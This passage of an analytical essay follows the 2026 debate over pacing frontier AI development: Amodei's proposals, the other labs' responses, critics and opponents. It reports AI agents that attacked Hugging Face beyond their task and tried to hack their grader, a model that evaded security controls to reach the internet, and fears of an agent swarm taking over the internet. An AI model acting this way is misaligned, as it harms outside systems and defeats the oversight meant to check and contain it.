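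One was the speed of AI progress, which he said had been drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. A November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, supports this claim for his own company, Anthropic. After examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI assistance explained much of the difference, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

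His other reason was an incident at OpenAI. In July, a swarm of the company's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to and their task didn't involve it. They had also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

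Both reasons depend to some extent on the buildout, although neither is about it. Companies need a great deal of inference compute to run large numbers of agents, but more chips alone would not have made the agents capable of research or a coordinated attack.

Amodei proposed three measures:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders such as METR would work inside each frontier company with much the same access as employees, and report incidents and broken commitments.
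- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- **Coordination with authoritarian governments.** The United States and its allies would seek agreements as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to accept the evaluators. Amodei's plan resembles AI Frontiers' proposal for inspectors in laboratories, except that the evaluators would not work for a rival government. The plan also addresses part of the 2023 objection about enforcement, because someone inside a company can see work that doesn't show up in satellite images.

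Amodei thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. But democracies could not gain that much time by slowing down alone. By his reasoning, they can slow down by no more than their lead over China, which he later put at 6 to 12 months most of the time. Under Gan's model, the wait could be somewhat longer.

### How the other laboratories responded

The heads of three rival laboratories endorsed the essay within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter but stayed out of the industry's more recent appeals, wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details still needed work.

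Altman, Musk and Hassabis took different positions. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Musk had suggested that competitors spend a week or two reviewing each other's new models, because he doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge them. Hassabis had proposed a standards body, probably funded by the industry, that would develop tests and assess models.

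In October, Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal that it would be wrong to regulate something people do not yet fully understand. He thought bad regulation would do more harm than none (程, 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*). His position is compatible with an industry-funded standards body, but much less so with the law Amodei wants.

OpenAI's position has also changed. In early 2023, the company raised the idea of limiting the growth of compute. In September 2026, it supported measures including common tests, incident reports and ways to track recursive self-improvement, but Huamani does not mention a limit on compute among them. OpenAI now depends on Stargate sites that are still under construction, which gives it a financial reason to avoid such a limit.

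Political pressure also helps explain the timing. Berkowitz notes that the midterm elections were 51 days away, data centers were unpopular, and members of Congress were demanding action on AI. An Anthropic employee had just resigned publicly, warning of catastrophe. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If so, voter anger over the buildout contributed to the September appeals, even though the executives talked about rogue agents.

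### Anthropic's speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he now wanted a law that could slow it. His plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). They would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government testers or licensed outsiders could block training as well as release, which closes a gap in the June proposal.

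The main new element is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A regulator could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei meant the wait to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding.

Anthropic voluntarily adopted a weaker version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable ones, although safety and security work can continue. It can continue capability research with older models, so the policy may delay its research by much less than two weeks.

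In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) could hardly find words for the offer. He supposed that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control. Six 14-day waits would postpone that by 84 days. By the same calculation, the proposed legal wait would postpone it by 360 to 540 days, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei says he wants. Both figures assume that developers accumulate nothing useful for the next model during the waits. Total AI compute grows by about 27 percent in 90 days at the 2026 rate, so the delay would probably be shorter.

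Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said no incident or specific concern had prompted this. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, contrasts this with OpenAI's decision in September to delay training its most powerful models after one had evaded security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

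A six-week delay equals between an eighth and a quarter of Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China. But if Anthropic's compute also grows 2.6-fold a year, the company will have about 12 percent more compute in January than in November. A training run that would have taken 90 days if started in November would take about 81 if started in January, which recovers about nine of the 42 days. During the delay, Anthropic can use the chips intended for the run to serve customers or do other research.

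Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, so Anthropic could end them. The table compares his proposals over the year.

| Essay in 2026 | Compute | Chips for China | Speed limit | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | No cap | Deny advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Slight slowdown, within the lead over authoritarian states | Any slowdown |
| June | Threshold for mandatory testing | Export controls | None, but governments can block deployment | The pace of training |
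| September | No cap | Export controls stay | Companies agree on limits, with government support | Evaluators, until governments require them |
| November | No cap | Tighter export controls | Legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and thresholds that can block training | Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay |

Amodei's policy on chips changed least. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI and partly credits export controls for the democracies' lead. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he supports the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The last would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location, which could also help treaty inspectors.

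Amodei's case for pacing relies on the buildout. A large American lead in compute lets companies slow down without China overtaking them, so he can support both more American chips and slower capability advances without contradiction. But Beijing would see the same lead as a reason to distrust an agreement.

### What the companies did with their money and models

None of the executives who endorsed pacing promised to build fewer data centers. SpaceXAI continued to expand Colossus 2. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering. That sum would pay for almost two one-gigawatt campuses, by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate. OpenAI, however, postponed its own listing.

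The companies may have been sincere about their pacing promises even though they kept spending. They had ordered much of this capacity before September, and they need chips for customers even if they train more slowly. But they can keep those promises and still have the capacity to speed up later, as critics of a pause warned in 2023.

Their decisions about models were also mixed. OpenAI had announced in August that it would slow the development of its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns, but in November OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic released its own, Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic then paused the general release of further frontier models until it had better classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests. Parekh reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including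 several senior leaders of capability research.

These transfers are probably better evidence of a slowdown than the 14-day wait, because people who work on safeguards are not improving the next model. Outsiders cannot easily measure the effect, but embedded evaluators could.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the short delay, according to ABC News. One day's trading proves little, but the rise makes it hard for the company to argue that shareholders would not allow such a delay.

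### Critics of the companies' sincerity

David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, people would know that the appeals were an attempt at regulatory capture (using regulation to protect established companies) or an election stunt. Anthropic's November measures partly meet that challenge.

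Karpf (2026), writing from the opposite political side in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive companies into a race to the bottom. But he doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to go public.

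His argument is strongest against voluntary promises and weaker against a law that uses outside testers and doesn't protect companies from state rules or lawsuits. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care.

Mowshowitz shares both of those aims but objects to Anthropic's whole strategy. Amodei wants the company to lead the field to pull competitors towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that this also encourages them to race towards superintelligence, and he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Häggström wants the company to stop unilaterally and say publicly why. Scott Alexander has argued against stopping unilaterally, while Mowshowitz and the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin have defended it.

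The buildout weakens the case for a unilateral stop because, if Anthropic stopped, another company could rent its chips. But it also makes a stop more visible, which strengthens the case: a leading developer's departure would be far more conspicuous now than any lab's refusal to train a model would have been in 2023.

### The continuing opposition to a slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown, saying that each laboratory already has the incentive and the responsibility to train its models safely, partly because it could face significant legal liability. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said market forces were sufficient and no new laws were necessary. He advised developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

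Liability works best when a court can identify the victim and make the company pay, so it would help little after damage on the scale Amodei fears. Huang also has a much larger commercial interest in the outcome than in 2023, because Nvidia's data-center revenue has multiplied since then. That interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but the buildout has made Nvidia one of the most powerful opponents of a slowdown.

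Opponents of a pause also still share Schmidt's fear about China. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley responded to the September appeals by saying that a slowdown would let less cautious adversaries catch up. Berkowitz observes that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. But unlike in 2023, the dispute is partly about how large the American lead is and how much of it to give up, because Amodei accepts that American companies should not slow by more than their lead.

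Other opponents fear that a pause would leave a few companies in control of AI. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to end open source and concentrate power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed deliberate pacing but said "a handful of entities" must not control it. The buildout had already given five companies most of the hardware. A law that allows only companies with approved safety systems to advance could give that advantage legal protection.

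Developers of open-weight models worry more specifically that Anthropic's preferred rules could fall hardest on their models, even without a ban. A company can withdraw or restrict a model it runs itself, but nobody can recall one that people have downloaded, so a regulator would have reason to demand more evidence of safety before an open model's release. Anthropic did not sign a July letter defending open models, according to Willison, and published its own position three days later. It said it had never advocated a ban on them, but warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks and wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

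Kapoor and Narayanan's views have changed considerably since they criticised the 2023 letter. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative, expect rapid improvement to continue and take the automation of AI research seriously, though they still don't assume that this automation leads to superintelligence. They expect AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt than on how capable the models are.

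They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected form of protection. This could include repairing software before attackers exploit it or preparing health services for an engineered disease. These measures would be useful whether or not development slows, and they do not require China's agreement or a register of chips. They would offer much less protection if Amodei is right that a swarm of agents could soon overwhelm the internet, because institutions rarely change within 6 to 12 months.
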